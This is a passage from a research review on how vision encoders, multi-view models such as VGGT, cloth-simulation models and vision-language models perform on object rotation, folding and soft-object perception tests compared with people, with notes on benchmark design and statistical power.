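| Three-dimensional rotation | 79.16% | Cube unfolding | 75.00% |
| Choosing a side view | 87.50% | Cube reconstruction | 72.92% |

Folding appears almost 15 points easier than rotation when paper folding is compared with three-dimensional rotation, but 17 points harder when cube reconstruction is compared with two-dimensional rotation. Researchers can run a pilot study with people to pair rotation and folding items by accuracy, and by response time where accuracy is near 100 percent.

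It may be impossible to match rotation and folding items on both geometry and difficulty. If people find folding harder even when the image change is equal, the only way to equalise their scores is to make the rotations larger or the wrong answers to the rotation items subtler, which undoes the geometric match. It is therefore better to build one set of items matched on geometry and another matched on difficulty, and see whether the network's result holds in both.

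The network's own scores must also fall in a range that allows comparison. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports results on text-only rotation and folding items, all with four options, so chance was 25 percent. The larger of two Qwen3-VL models scored 78 percent on easy rotation and 89 on easy folding, but 61 on hard rotation and 36 on hard folding. The study drew no conclusions from scores below 35 percent, ten points above chance.

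Even when both scores start above the floor, unequal starting points can make drops in accuracy hard to compare. Altering the model's internal activity lowered accuracy by 46 points on hard rotation and by 5 on hard folding. But hard folding started only 11 points above chance, so the difference is weak evidence that the change affected rotation more. With two options, the same rule would put the floor at 60 percent. A ceiling rule for scores near 100 percent would be just as useful.

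### Visual anagrams

A network might still distinguish two cards by a small local detail, such as the corner where the panels meet. Visual anagrams address this problem by using the same pieces to form two different objects. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

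A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. With nine possible animals, random guessing succeeds on about 1 pair in 81. A network that relied only on which patches were present, and ignored their arrangement, would give the same answer twice and score zero.

The joins between neighbouring patches could reveal the answer. To check, Doshi and colleagues tested three BagNets, networks whose units each respond to an area of the image at most 33 pixels wide. The three got 2, 1 and 4 of the 72 pairs right, so the joins seem to help very little. The test also separates networks that perform similarly on ordinary photographs. Of two networks with about 75 percent accuracy on photographs, a SigLIP model, which learned by matching images to text, scored 78 percent on the anagrams, while a model that learned from category labels scored 24 percent.

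The study also offers a precedent for the prediction table. Doshi and colleagues compared embeddings for three types of image pairs, with 60 pairs of each type. The pairs had the same patches showing different animals, different patches showing the same animal, or different patches showing different animals. Pairs with shared patches should be the most alike if local parts drive similarity, while pairs showing the same animal should be the most alike if the whole arrangement does. In ResNet-50, an older network, shared patches had the most influence on similarity in every layer. In a large EVA-CLIP model, they had the most influence in the early layers but no longer mattered by the final layers, where the animal determined similarity.

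Anagrams rearrange the same parts into a different object, so they can help with the different-object columns of the table. They cannot replace the folding items, because folding changes an object's shape while keeping it the same object. A researcher could make a wrong card by rearranging tiles of the original card's print, then fold both cards in the same way so that the tiles narrow equally. Doshi and colleagues note that their test concerns whole objects and does not directly probe how parts combine, so a high anagram score would not guarantee success with joints.

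In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone used anagrams that are rotated rather than rearranged. One of their images looks like a dog, and the same image turned 90 degrees looks like a boot. A network whose embeddings didn't change with rotation would produce the same embedding for both, so images like these can show whether a high rotation score comes from insensitivity to orientation.

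Turning an image also changes its orientation and sometimes its aspect ratio. To check whether this explained their results, Boger and Firestone replaced the objects with featureless blobs that kept both properties. With the anagrams, 145 people searched about 76 milliseconds faster when the displays mixed animals and inanimate objects. With the blobs, the advantage was 2 milliseconds, which was indistinguishable from zero. The same control would suit the cards. If a network still passes when plain silhouettes replace the cards, the outline alone is enough to pass the test.

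### How many pairs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 400 pairs of images in each condition and 75 percent accuracy, this is

$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 400} = 0.0217$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. A comparison between rotation and folding contains the error of both scores, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.17 = 3.06$ points. A 10-point difference is then about 3.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

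Smaller differences need many more items. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes how many are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given gap. When accuracies are near 75 percent, the usual approximation gives about 300 pairs per condition for a 10-point gap and nearly 1,200 for a 5-point gap. The first version of *MentisOculi* has 30 items per level. At 75 percent accuracy, the difference between two sets of 30 has a standard error of 11 points, so a 10-point gap at a single level could easily arise by chance.

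The formula assumes that the items are independent, but 400 pairs made from 40 cards are not independent. A network that does badly on one card will probably fail several of that card's ten pairs. With a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same card, the standard error of each score rises from 2.2 to 3.6 points. If the two conditions use separate sets of cards, the 10-point difference is then just under twice its standard error. Miller found that allowing for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

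Using the same cards in both conditions recovers some precision, because a card that is hard to recognise tends to lower both scores. If the items were otherwise independent and results within matched pairs correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 3.1 to 2.2 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a comparable example in which two language models answer the same 164 programming questions. Comparing them question by question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Repetition can help with vision-language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next. A vision encoder normally returns the same embedding for the same image, so only more cards can add precision.

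## What rotation tests show about vision models

Researchers have already given vision models the rotation half of the test, and one model scores as high as people. But no object in these tests changes shape, so a network that represents rigid shape and one that represents parts and joints should both pass.

### A trained classifier on every layer

Mason and colleagues tested four families of vision encoder, each in three sizes, on their pairs of same and mirrored objects. The families differ mainly in how they learned. ViT learned to predict category labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, by producing similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of one image. The datasets included the block shapes, strings of letters, and realistic scenes of fruit on a table.

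These encoders cut an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch at every layer. Mason and colleagues averaged the lists over all patches, which gave one embedding per image at each layer. They trained a small classifier that reduces each embedding in a pair to 128 numbers, takes the absolute difference and converts it into a probability that the objects are the same. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a separate classifier for each layer and dataset. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

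When the block shapes differed only by a turn about the vertical axis, every model beat chance at some layer. Most did best in their middle layers and lost accuracy towards the end. When the camera's height could also vary freely, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded, and only around layer 18, so a test of the final embeddings alone would have missed its success.

Mason and colleagues also tried a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. It failed at every layer, so learning from unlabelled images is not enough by itself.

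Mason and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a block shape as it turned through 360 degrees about the vertical axis. In the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the points formed a smooth circle in order of angle at layer 16 but not at layer 3. The activity at layer 16 is therefore equivariant, meaning it changes in step with the object's rotation, at least for this simple kind of turn.

Accuracy fell as the permitted rotation grew. Mason and colleagues compare this to human response times, but the resemblance is loose, since Shepard and Metzler's participants took longer when the angle was large and still made few errors.

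### Finding the odd one out

In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced MOCHI, a benchmark of more than 2,000 sets of three images. Two images in each set show one object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different object. The objects include chairs, cars and invented abstract shapes. Scores are normalised so that 0 is chance and 100 percent is perfect. With three images to choose from, a score of 50 percent means that two thirds of the answers were right.

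People scored 78 percent, and the best encoder, the largest DINOv2, scored 44. MAE was again at chance.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, used images from MOCHI and data from more than 300 people to test multi-view models, which process several images together. The most successful was VGGT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Given one or more images of a scene, VGGT estimates each camera's position and the distance from the camera to the surface shown at each pixel. It processes each image separately with DINOv2, then passes all the images through layers that alternate between relating patches within an image and relating patches across images.

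| | Normalised accuracy | Equivalent on a three-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 89% correct |
| People | 78.9% | 86% correct |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% | 52% correct |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically reliable. Many of the objects were abstract shapes, so familiar views of a category are unlikely to explain VGGT's score. Bonnen and colleagues also tested three other multi-view models and none reached human accuracy, so multi-view training does not guarantee such a score.

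### The confidence readout

VGGT was never trained to find an odd one out, so Bonnen and colleagues needed a readout that used something it already produces. Along with each pixel's depth, VGGT outputs a confidence. During training, the penalty for a pixel is roughly

$$ce - \alpha \log c$$

where $e$ is the error in depth, $c$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant. Higher confidence makes an error more costly, but the second term rewards confidence. For a given error, the penalty is smallest when $c = \alpha/e$. Training therefore pushes confidence up where errors are usually small and down where they are usually large.

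A second view of the same surface helps to fix its depth. Bonnen and colleagues therefore assumed that confidence would be higher when both images showed the same object. Their readout has three steps:

1. Run VGGT on each of the three possible pairs of images.
2. Average the confidence over the pixels in each pair.
3. Choose the image whose two pairs have the lowest average confidence.

Suppose images A and A′ show the same object, and B shows another. If the confidences are 5 for A with A′, 3 for A with B and 2.5 for A′ with B, the averages are 4 for A, 3.75 for A′ and 2.75 for B. The readout correctly chooses B, which has the lowest average. This readout is zero-shot because nothing in the procedure is trained on the task.

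People also tend to find trials harder when the gap in VGGT's confidence is smaller. In the example, the matching pair's confidence exceeds the average of the other two by 2.25. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by the size of this gap. People got 63.0 percent of trials right in the group with the smallest gap and 92.5 percent in the group with the largest.

Confidence is still an imperfect measure of whether two views agree. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) found that VGGT and similar models can produce dense geometry from unrelated scenes, repeated images and random noise. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested VGGT on deliberately difficult image pairs and found that it badly misjudged the camera positions in 35 percent of them. When one failed and one successful pair were picked at random, VGGT's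 confidence was lower for the failed pair 79.7 percent of the time. A classifier trained on VGGT's internal activity ranked such pairs correctly 93.5 percent of the time.

The network's activity thus contains evidence that the views disagree, but its confidence does not reflect this evidence. Srinivasan and Nordström found the evidence only in the second half of the layers that combine the images. The odd-one-out readout is less vulnerable to errors in confidence than a fixed confidence threshold would be, because it only ranks three pairs from the same trial.

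### Solution layers and response times

Bonnen and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the network solved each trial. At each of 24 layers, they compared the images' patch embeddings and chose the image least similar to the other two. The solution layer is the earliest one at which this choice is correct and remains so in all later layers.

People took longer on trials with later solution layers, by about 31 milliseconds per layer. Their average time rose from 3,238 milliseconds in the fastest group of trials to 4,240 in the slowest. The correlation across groups was 0.80, but averaging within groups removes much of the variation between trials. After Bonnen and colleagues controlled for VGGT's confidence, the remaining correlation was 0.16.

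Bonnen and colleagues caution that the match may come from shared demands of the task, such as its difficulty, rather than a shared method. People move their eyes and gather information over several seconds, while VGGT processes the images in a single pass. It is also unclear whether layers and response times are comparable at all.

### DINOv2 under two kinds of readout

DINOv2-Large scored differently in the two MOCHI studies. It got 28.5 percent in the 2026 study, which compared embeddings directly by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It got 40 percent in the 2024 study, where Bonnen and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences between embeddings. The classifier learned from other sets of images in the same category, then judged whether a new pair showed the same object.

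The gap of 11.5 points is only a rough estimate of what training adds, because the two averages may not cover exactly the same trials. But the 2024 study also compared the two readouts on the same trials, and the trained classifier did reliably better. DINOv2's embeddings therefore contain some information about object identity that plain similarity doesn't capture. Even with the trained classifier, DINOv2 performed far worse than people.

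Mason and colleagues' results are harder to compare with these scores because the wrong answers in their test are mirror images, while MOCHI's are different objects, which may have a different outline or an extra part. In the 2024 study, DINOv2 came close to human accuracy on some sets with dissimilar objects and fell to chance on some with similar ones. VGGT's high score on MOCHI does not show that it can tell an object from its mirror image.

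The studies also differ in which layers they used. Both MOCHI studies used DINOv2's final output, while Mason and colleagues found that the middle layers were usually better for rotation. Training a classifier on a middle layer might raise DINOv2's MOCHI score further, though DINOv2 failed on Mason and colleagues' unrestricted rotations at every layer and model size.

### A network built to rotate

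A high score on these tests does not show that a network rotates anything internally. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that does rotate objects internally, with a design based partly on experiments in virtual reality.

Nineteen people compared pairs of ten-cube shapes that differed by a rotation of 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees about the vertical axis. Khazoum and colleagues excluded four participants for atypical behaviour. In one version of the task, participants could use a thumbstick to turn one of the shapes before answering. The shape disappeared while it turned, and a ball moving around a ring showed the angle, so participants could not watch for the shapes to line up.

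People using a thumbstick made only about one turn per trial, of 73 degrees on average, and typically stopped with the shapes within 45 degrees of each other. Some people also answered quickly at large angles without a thumbstick. Khazoum and colleagues conclude that mental rotation can proceed in jumps, whereas Shepard and Metzler's estimate of 60 degrees per second suggests a steady turn. Moving a thumbstick differs from imagining a movement, but response times rose with the angle in both versions of the task.

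The resulting network has three stages:

- The first turns an image into a three-dimensional grid of numbers that can be rotated directly.
- The second converts the grid into a list of nine directions, such as up, left or back, that trace the path from cube to cube. The list stays the same over a quarter of a full turn and then changes.
- The third compares two lists and either answers "same" or "mirror image" or selects a turn of 90 degrees in either direction or 180 degrees. After a turn, the second and third stages run again.

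The network was right 96.1 percent of the time on shapes it had not seen in training. People scored 91.1 percent without the thumbstick and 95.3 percent with it. The network averaged no turns at 0 degrees, 0.71 at 60 degrees and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees. Its number of turns therefore accounts for part of the rise in human response times, but not the extra time people take at 180 degrees.

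Khazoum and colleagues then removed parts of the network to see what each contributed. When they retrained the last stage to answer without making any turns, accuracy was 97.0 percent. The network can therefore solve the task without rotation, given a suitable description of the shapes.

They also trained ordinary image networks directly on the pairs. These networks were nearly perfect on the training shapes but at chance on new ones, except when the rotation was in the picture plane. Mason and colleagues' encoders had already been trained on large image collections, so they may not fail in the same way. Still, any trained readout for rotation should be tested on shapes that were not in its training data.

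Folding the object would change the list of directions into one that describes a different rigid shape. For example, if part of the list is "up, up, right, right" and the second arm swings 90 degrees about the elbow to point backwards, that part becomes "up, up, back, back". The network cannot record that the arm has swung, and its last stage has no output for "same object, folded".

### Why VGGT may fail on folding

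VGGT could have succeeded on MOCHI by representing either rigid three-dimensional shape or parts and joints. VGGT's training and the way the readout works both make rigid shape the more likely explanation.

On a plain background, turning an object changes the image in the same way as moving the camera around it, apart from changes in lighting. VGGT can therefore account for a rotated card by estimating a new camera position, so that both views fit one solid shape. No single camera position can account for a folded card, because only one of its panels has turned.

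The card has two panels, each 5 cm wide. If the estimated camera position fits the panel that stayed still, a fold of angle $\theta$ puts the outer edge of the other panel out of place by $2 \times 5 \times \sin(\theta/2)$ cm, which is 0.9 cm at 10 degrees, 5 cm at 60 and 7.1 cm at 90. The prediction is that the confidence readout will separate the same card from a different card when they rotate, and that this separation will shrink as the fold angle grows.

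An odd-one-out trial could show this failure. It would present a flat card, the same card folded by 90 degrees, and the mirror-image card also folded by 90 degrees. The two folded cards have the same angle between their panels, so their geometry may match more closely than that of the flat and folded views of one card. The readout would then choose the flat card as the odd one out instead of the mirror-image card.

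Tests on changing scenes give the prediction some support. Wang and colleagues report that the original VGGT handles minor non-rigid motion but fails under substantial non-rigid deformation. In *VGGT4D*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a marked drop in performance when moving objects dominate a scene. They also found that VGGT's deeper layers tend to suppress pixels that do not fit a consistent geometry, though this varied between scenes.

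Other results from moving scenes are better. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on one set of videos, VGGT's camera-tracking error was 0.017, against 0.156 for MonST3R, a model adapted to moving scenes. *Dense Dynamic Scene Reconstruction and Camera Pose Estimation from Multi-View Videos* (2026) describes a faster version of VGGT as robust to moving objects. But a static background can reveal the camera's position even when an object in front of it moves, and a card on a plain background lacks that cue. These tests also measure camera position, not whether a model can tell that two images show the same object.

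The prediction could fail because VGGT can estimate depth from a single image, so its confidence might stay high for a folded card even if the other view does not match. If it also stayed high for a different card, the readout would not distinguish the folded card from the different one. Lighting is another complication. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) reports that VGGT degrades only slightly under most changes of lighting and colour but fails more often under extreme ones. Flat cards with a printed brightness step would help show whether a drop in confidence comes from the fold or its shading.

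Even if the confidence readout fails, VGGT's internal activity might still follow the card. Bonnen and colleagues found that, in a middle layer, a point on one view of an object was linked most strongly to the same part of the object in the other view. Such links could in principle survive a fold. Wang and colleagues put VGGT's features into a program that tracks points in videos and trained the combination further. On one benchmark, the share of visible points it tracked accurately rose from 78.9 to 84.0 percent. The prediction therefore concerns the confidence readout, and a readout that compares points on the surface might do better.

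It also applies mainly to models trained on static scenes. VGGT's training data included some moving scenes, and newer models were trained on many more. *MGOE* (2026) lists several variants built for moving scenes, including two that separate moving regions from static ones. Separating a card's moving panel from its still one would not show that a model represents the two as one card.

In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to VGGT on more than 15 times as many annotated sequences, including many with moving content. On Sintel, a set of animated film clips, it scored 40.0 for camera estimation, compared with 22.5 for the previous best model. Like VGGT, it outputs a depth and a confidence for each pixel, so researchers could apply the same readout to both models with the same cards. If training on mostly static scenes causes the failure, folding should lower VGGT-Ω's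 score less than VGGT's. A smaller drop would support that explanation but not prove it, because the two models also differ in architecture and amount of training data.

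## What tests with cloth and soft objects show

The cards in the matched test fold along a single crease, but cloth can bend or crease almost anywhere, so a T-shirt looks very different on a person, on a hook and in a heap on a chair. Distances along its surface hardly change, because most cloth stretches only a little. Wrinkles are hard to describe in words, unlike the creases in a paper-folding puzzle, so a model can't easily turn the problem into text.

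A cloth's stiffness and weight stay the same however it moves, but they affect the image only in combination with the forces acting on the cloth. A light cloth in a weak wind can look much like a heavy cloth in a strong one. To judge stiffness or weight, a viewer has to separate the effects of the material from those of the forces.

### Matching cloths by stiffness and mass

Bi, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models reveal that intuitive physics underlies visual processing of soft objects*, made 80 animations of square cloths with five levels of stiffness and four of mass, but the same size, thickness and texture. Each cloth appeared in four scenes. In one, a box slid down a ramp into the hanging cloth. In the others, the cloth fell onto a wooden frame, lay over a table that began to spin, or blew in the wind.

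On each trial, people watched animations of a target cloth and two test cloths, then chose the test cloth that was as stiff as the target. The three animations always showed different scenes and mass varied at random, so the correct cloth could look very different from the target. In a second experiment, people matched the cloths by mass while stiffness varied. Each experiment had 100 participants.

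Bi and colleagues gave the same trials to two computer models. One was a small neural network that an earlier team had designed to judge the physical properties of non-rigid materials. Bi and colleagues trained it further on 6,322 cloth videos from the four scenes. In each trial, it chose the test cloth whose estimated stiffness or mass was closer to the target's. The other model, Woven, simulates how cloth moves.

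The researchers then adjusted both models to match people's average accuracy on stiffness. They used the network from the stage of training at which its accuracy was closest to people's, and they changed Woven's settings, such as the amount of noise. They did not adjust either model for mass.

| | People | Woven | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stiffness | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Accuracy on mass | 51% | 53% | 65% |
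| Correlation with people's accuracy pattern, stiffness | | .84 | .49 |
| Correlation with people's accuracy pattern, mass | | .86 | .25 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Bi and colleagues calculated the correlations by grouping the trials by difficulty and comparing each model's accuracy with people's across the groups. On stiffness, Woven accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in people's accuracy and the network for 24 percent, even though people, Woven and the network had the same average accuracy. On mass, the figures were 74 percent for Woven and 6 percent for the network.

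### How Woven infers stiffness

Woven treats a cloth as a grid of points with springs between them. It starts from the known opening arrangement of the scene and tries out values for the mass $m$, the stiffness $s$ and the strength of the wind $e$. For each combination, it simulates the next few moments and computes a depth image, which records how far each visible point is from the camera. It compares this with the depth image from the actual animation and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule:

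$$P(m, s, e \mid \text{video}) \propto P(\text{video} \mid m, s, e)\,P(m)\,P(s)\,P(e)$$

A combination becomes more probable if its simulated cloth moves like the cloth in the animation. Woven can't test every combination, so it keeps 20 at a time and revises them as the animation continues.

To match stiffness, Woven simulates each test scene using its stiffness estimates for the target, while allowing the mass and wind to differ. It then chooses the animation it can reproduce better. Woven is by design what would be called an object-level world model in a network, since it predicts the cloth's movement from its estimate of the cloth's properties.

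Mass is harder for Woven to estimate because a light cloth in a weak wind can produce depth images similar to those of a heavy cloth in a strong wind. Woven's estimates of mass therefore shift with its estimates of the wind, while its estimates of stiffness barely change.

Bi and colleagues predicted that differences in mass would help people more on trials without the wind scene than on trials with it, and that differences in stiffness would not show this pattern. Both parts of the prediction held for people and for Woven. In the network, differences in mass helped more on trials with the wind scene.

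### What a score near chance can hide

When people tried to match cloths by mass, their choices mostly followed stiffness, so a model could have a pattern to predict even though their score of 51 percent was close to chance. Suppose they were right 70 percent of the time when the correct cloth was also closer to the target in stiffness, and 30 percent of the time when the wrong cloth was closer. With equal numbers of both kinds of trial, they would average 50 percent despite this strong pattern.

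Woven makes mistakes similar to people's because its fairly accurate estimate of the target's stiffness also influences its choice when the task is to match mass. Its mass estimates are too vague to have much influence in the stiffness task. A simpler version of Woven that only compared the estimated masses of the target and test cloths also scored at chance on mass, but its errors did not line up with people's, so low accuracy alone does not explain why Woven's do.

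The network did better than people at judging mass, which makes it a worse model of human vision but not necessarily worse at judging cloth. It may have used visual cues to mass that people don't use. In *Estimating the Material Properties of Fabric from Video*, Bouman, Xiao and colleagues (2013) had already predicted the measured stiffness and density of real fabrics using a regression on video features, with no simulation. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model simulates cloth.

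The cues the network relied on might also be specific to the four scenes, all of which were in its training data. Training it without the wind scene and then testing it on wind would help test whether this is so. A network that had learned something about the material should still do fairly well.

Woven also had the advantage of using the same physics software that produced the animations. It received depth images and the opening arrangement of each scene, while the network received small colour frames. Training the network on all four scenes reduced Woven's advantage but probably did not eliminate it.

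People are not a reliable standard for soft objects in general, either. They did better than chance at judging mass in earlier studies that compared cloths within a single scene, but they judge knots poorly. *Tangled Physics* suggests this may be because human physical reasoning works best for rigid objects.

### Using the method for rotation and folding

The same method would suit the two-panel cards. A researcher could adjust each network, for example by adding noise to its embeddings, until its accuracy on rotation matched people's. Testing the adjusted networks on folding, with no further changes, would then show whether they also make the same errors as people.

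The invented scores below show why averages are not enough. People and both networks average 65 percent on folding.

| Fold angle | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 80% | 78% | 55% |
| 60° | 70% | 72% | 60% |
| 90° | 60% | 58% | 70% |
| 120° | 50% | 52% | 75% |

Network A's scores correlate with people's at .99, and network B's at −.99. Four groups are too few for a real test because chance alone can produce large correlations. Bi and colleagues used many more, crossing eight levels of difference in stiffness with seven in mass.

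A network whose results resemble people's may still not represent objects. Network A's falling scores would also fit a reliance on rigid shape, so the researcher should compare each network's errors with both people's errors and the predictions for the four candidate representations. If network A also chose a wrong card whenever one matched in rigid shape, reliance on rigid shape would be the better explanation.

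### Recognising an object under a cloth

*Perception of 3D shape integrates intuitive physics and analysis-by-synthesis* (Yildirim, Siegel and colleagues, 2023) used cloth to hide rigid objects, whereas Bi and colleagues studied perception of the cloth itself. The 174 participants saw a target object, such as a chair or an aeroplane, and chose which of two bare objects it was. Some participants saw the target completely covered by a cloth, and others saw it bare. The objects appeared in different orientations, so both groups had to account for rotation. On half of the trials, the wrong answer came from the same category as the target.

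People beat chance in every condition, including the hardest, in which they had one second to match a covered object and both choices came from the same category. Average accuracy ranged from 73 percent for covered objects shown for one second to 93 percent for uncovered objects with no time limit.

Yildirim and colleagues compared people with three image networks trained to label photographs: AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. They report AlexNet's results in detail because neither of the others was more accurate. AlexNet, tested with a zero-shot readout that compared embeddings, fell to chance on covered objects when both choices came from the same category. Further training on images of 50 covered objects improved its overall accuracy but left it near chance on these same-category trials.

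They also built a simulation model. It guesses an object's shape and orientation, drapes a virtual cloth over that object and compares the resulting image with the one it received. It uses the results of all its earlier guesses to choose the next one. The model's accuracy best matched people's after 48 guesses when people had one second, 80 when they had two, and 110 when they had no time limit. It also needed more guesses on trials that took people longer.

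With no time limit, the simulation model's accuracy on individual covered trials correlated with people's at .62. People's accuracy correlated at about .80 between two random halves of the participants, so the model left some consistent human behaviour unexplained. On same-category trials with covered objects, the simulation model still had a correlation of .44 with people, while the further-trained AlexNet's pattern of errors was unrelated to theirs.

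The simulation model used AlexNet's features to compare the two pictures, so it was not a complete alternative to neural networks. When Yildirim and colleagues replaced those features with raw pixels, the model needed about 30 more guesses and matched people less well. AlexNet's features were therefore useful for comparing two covered objects, even though they failed to match a covered object to a bare one.

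For one possible readout, a researcher could use software to fold a virtual copy of the flat card, then compare its embedding with that of the folded card in the test picture. A good match would show that the embedding records the folded shape accurately, but not that the network connects the folded card with the flat one, because the software would have done the folding.

### Separating the cloth from the object

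Some ridges in draped cloth come from the object underneath, and others are only wrinkles. In *The Veiled Virgin illustrates visual segmentation of shape by cause*, Phillips and Fleming (2020) first tested whether people can tell them apart with pictures of a marble bust that appears to show a face through a thin veil. Forty people painted the features that seemed to come from the face and those that seemed to come from the veil. For most participants, the two sets of marks overlapped less than chance would predict.

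Because people know what faces look like, Phillips and Fleming repeated the task with three unfamiliar shapes, each draped several times. The ridges that 68 people attributed to the hidden shape stayed similar from one draping to the next, while those they attributed to the cloth changed. Three-dimensional scans supported their judgments. In 11 of the 12 drapings, the cloth lay closer to the hidden shape where people had marked the shape than where they had marked wrinkles.

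A simple classifier using seven measurements, such as depth and elongation, predicted which cause people would choose for 82.5 percent of 154 marked regions. Its depth measurements came from the scans, not the pictures, so this doesn't show that a network could do the same from an image. But it suggests that cloth can be separated from object without a full simulation once the surface's depth is known.

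Wong, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing Soft Materials Draped Over Objects*, tested whether people make this distinction even when the task doesn't require it. Participants saw two pictures of a cloth-covered object, each for less than a second, and said whether the pictures were identical. The object was a long block with a shorter block attached. When the pictures differed, either the cloth had fallen differently over the same object, or the shorter block had moved along the longer one.

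| Pictures | Participants | Noticed a change in the object | Noticed a change in the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 200 | 62% | 44% |
| Full images, repeated | 400 | 61.5% | 34% |
| Silhouettes | 200 | 68% | 70% |
| Silhouettes, repeated | 400 | 65% | 61.5% |

People noticed changes to the object more often than changes in how the cloth was draped, but not when the pictures were silhouettes, which removed the wrinkles inside the outline. The size of the change in the image could not explain this difference, because Wong and colleagues chose pictures in which re-draping the cloth always changed more pixels than moving the block did. Re-draping also always produced a larger change in a late layer of VGG16, with an average squared distance of 7,459, compared with 5,631 for moving the block.

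A readout that compared those VGG16 embeddings would therefore count the re-draped object as more different than the altered one, whereas people did the opposite. This is weak evidence about VGG16 in general, because Wong and colleagues selected pictures with this property, but the design would work well for testing other networks. Moving the shorter block changes where the parts join, much as the wrong card in a matched pair does, while re-draping changes the appearance but not the hidden object. A network that represents the hidden object should therefore produce more similar embeddings for the re-draped pair than for the altered pair.

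### Whether other networks would do better

These experiments tested a narrow range of networks. Bi and colleagues tested one small architecture and say they did not aim to decide whether neural networks in general can explain how people see soft objects. They suggest that networks of a different design could do parts of what Woven does. Yildirim and colleagues tested three networks that date from 2012 to 2016 and learned from still photographs.

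*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* leaves open the possibility that features learned for recognition could also handle cloth-covered objects. Larger networks may do better, and networks trained on video have a more specific advantage because video can show the same cloth in many shapes. Rigid objects provide a precedent, since earlier networks fell well short of people until Bonnen and colleagues found a multi-view model that matched them.

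Researchers can test this directly, because Bi and colleagues have released their human data and code, and Yildirim and colleagues have released their pictures. Higher accuracy on the same-category trials with covered objects would be informative by itself, because AlexNet stayed near chance on them. Accuracy alone is not enough for the cloth animations, because the original network already matched people on stiffness and outperformed them on mass. To challenge Woven as an account of human vision, a newer network set to 66 percent accuracy on stiffness would also have to confuse mass with stiffness the way people do.

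## Rotation and folding questions put to vision-language models

Several groups have tested vision-language models on rotation and folding questions and published the scores, but newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

### One benchmark with both kinds of question

SpatialViz-Bench has 1,180 multiple-choice questions, including 260 on rotation and 360 on folding. In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave the whole set to 27 models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 45 percent. Eight graduate students in mechanical engineering and computer science answered 72 questions each and averaged 82 percent.

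| | All rotation | All folding | 3D rotation only | Hole-punched paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.6% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 93.8% |
| o1 | 46.9% | 29.7% | 28.8% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.2% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.2% |
| Random guesses | 27.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Of the 27 models, 21 scored higher on rotation than on folding. For o1 the gap is 17 points, more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But most of the others scored close to what guessing would give, and even the random guesses scored 6 points higher on rotation.

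The rotation and folding items are also too poorly matched for o1's gap to be much evidence about folding. Its rotation average comes mainly from turning flat pictures in the plane (62.5 percent) and choosing an object's side view (49 percent). On three-dimensional rotation, o1 did no better than on hole-punched paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 11 points better on hole-punched paper than on three-dimensional rotation, the reverse of the order of its folding and rotation averages. With 80 and 120 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

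Later in 2025, *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* reported that GPT-5 scored over 60 points lower on three-dimensional rotation than on two-dimensional rotation. That gap is far larger than the gap between rotation and folding for any model in the table. Newer scores on this benchmark are hard to find. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, copies its figures from Wang and colleagues' paper because no live leaderboard has the current numbers.

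### Listing every hole

MentalBlackboard, which Yilmaz and colleagues released in February 2026, includes a prediction task. A model receives the folding steps and the position, shape, size and direction of each punched hole. It must list the unfolding steps and every hole in the unfolded sheet. In some items, the folded sheet is also rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

The text version leaves out the direction in which each hole points, so the fairest comparison ignores direction in the other formats too. These are the shares of 315 items on which a model listed every hole correctly:

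| | Video | Still images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

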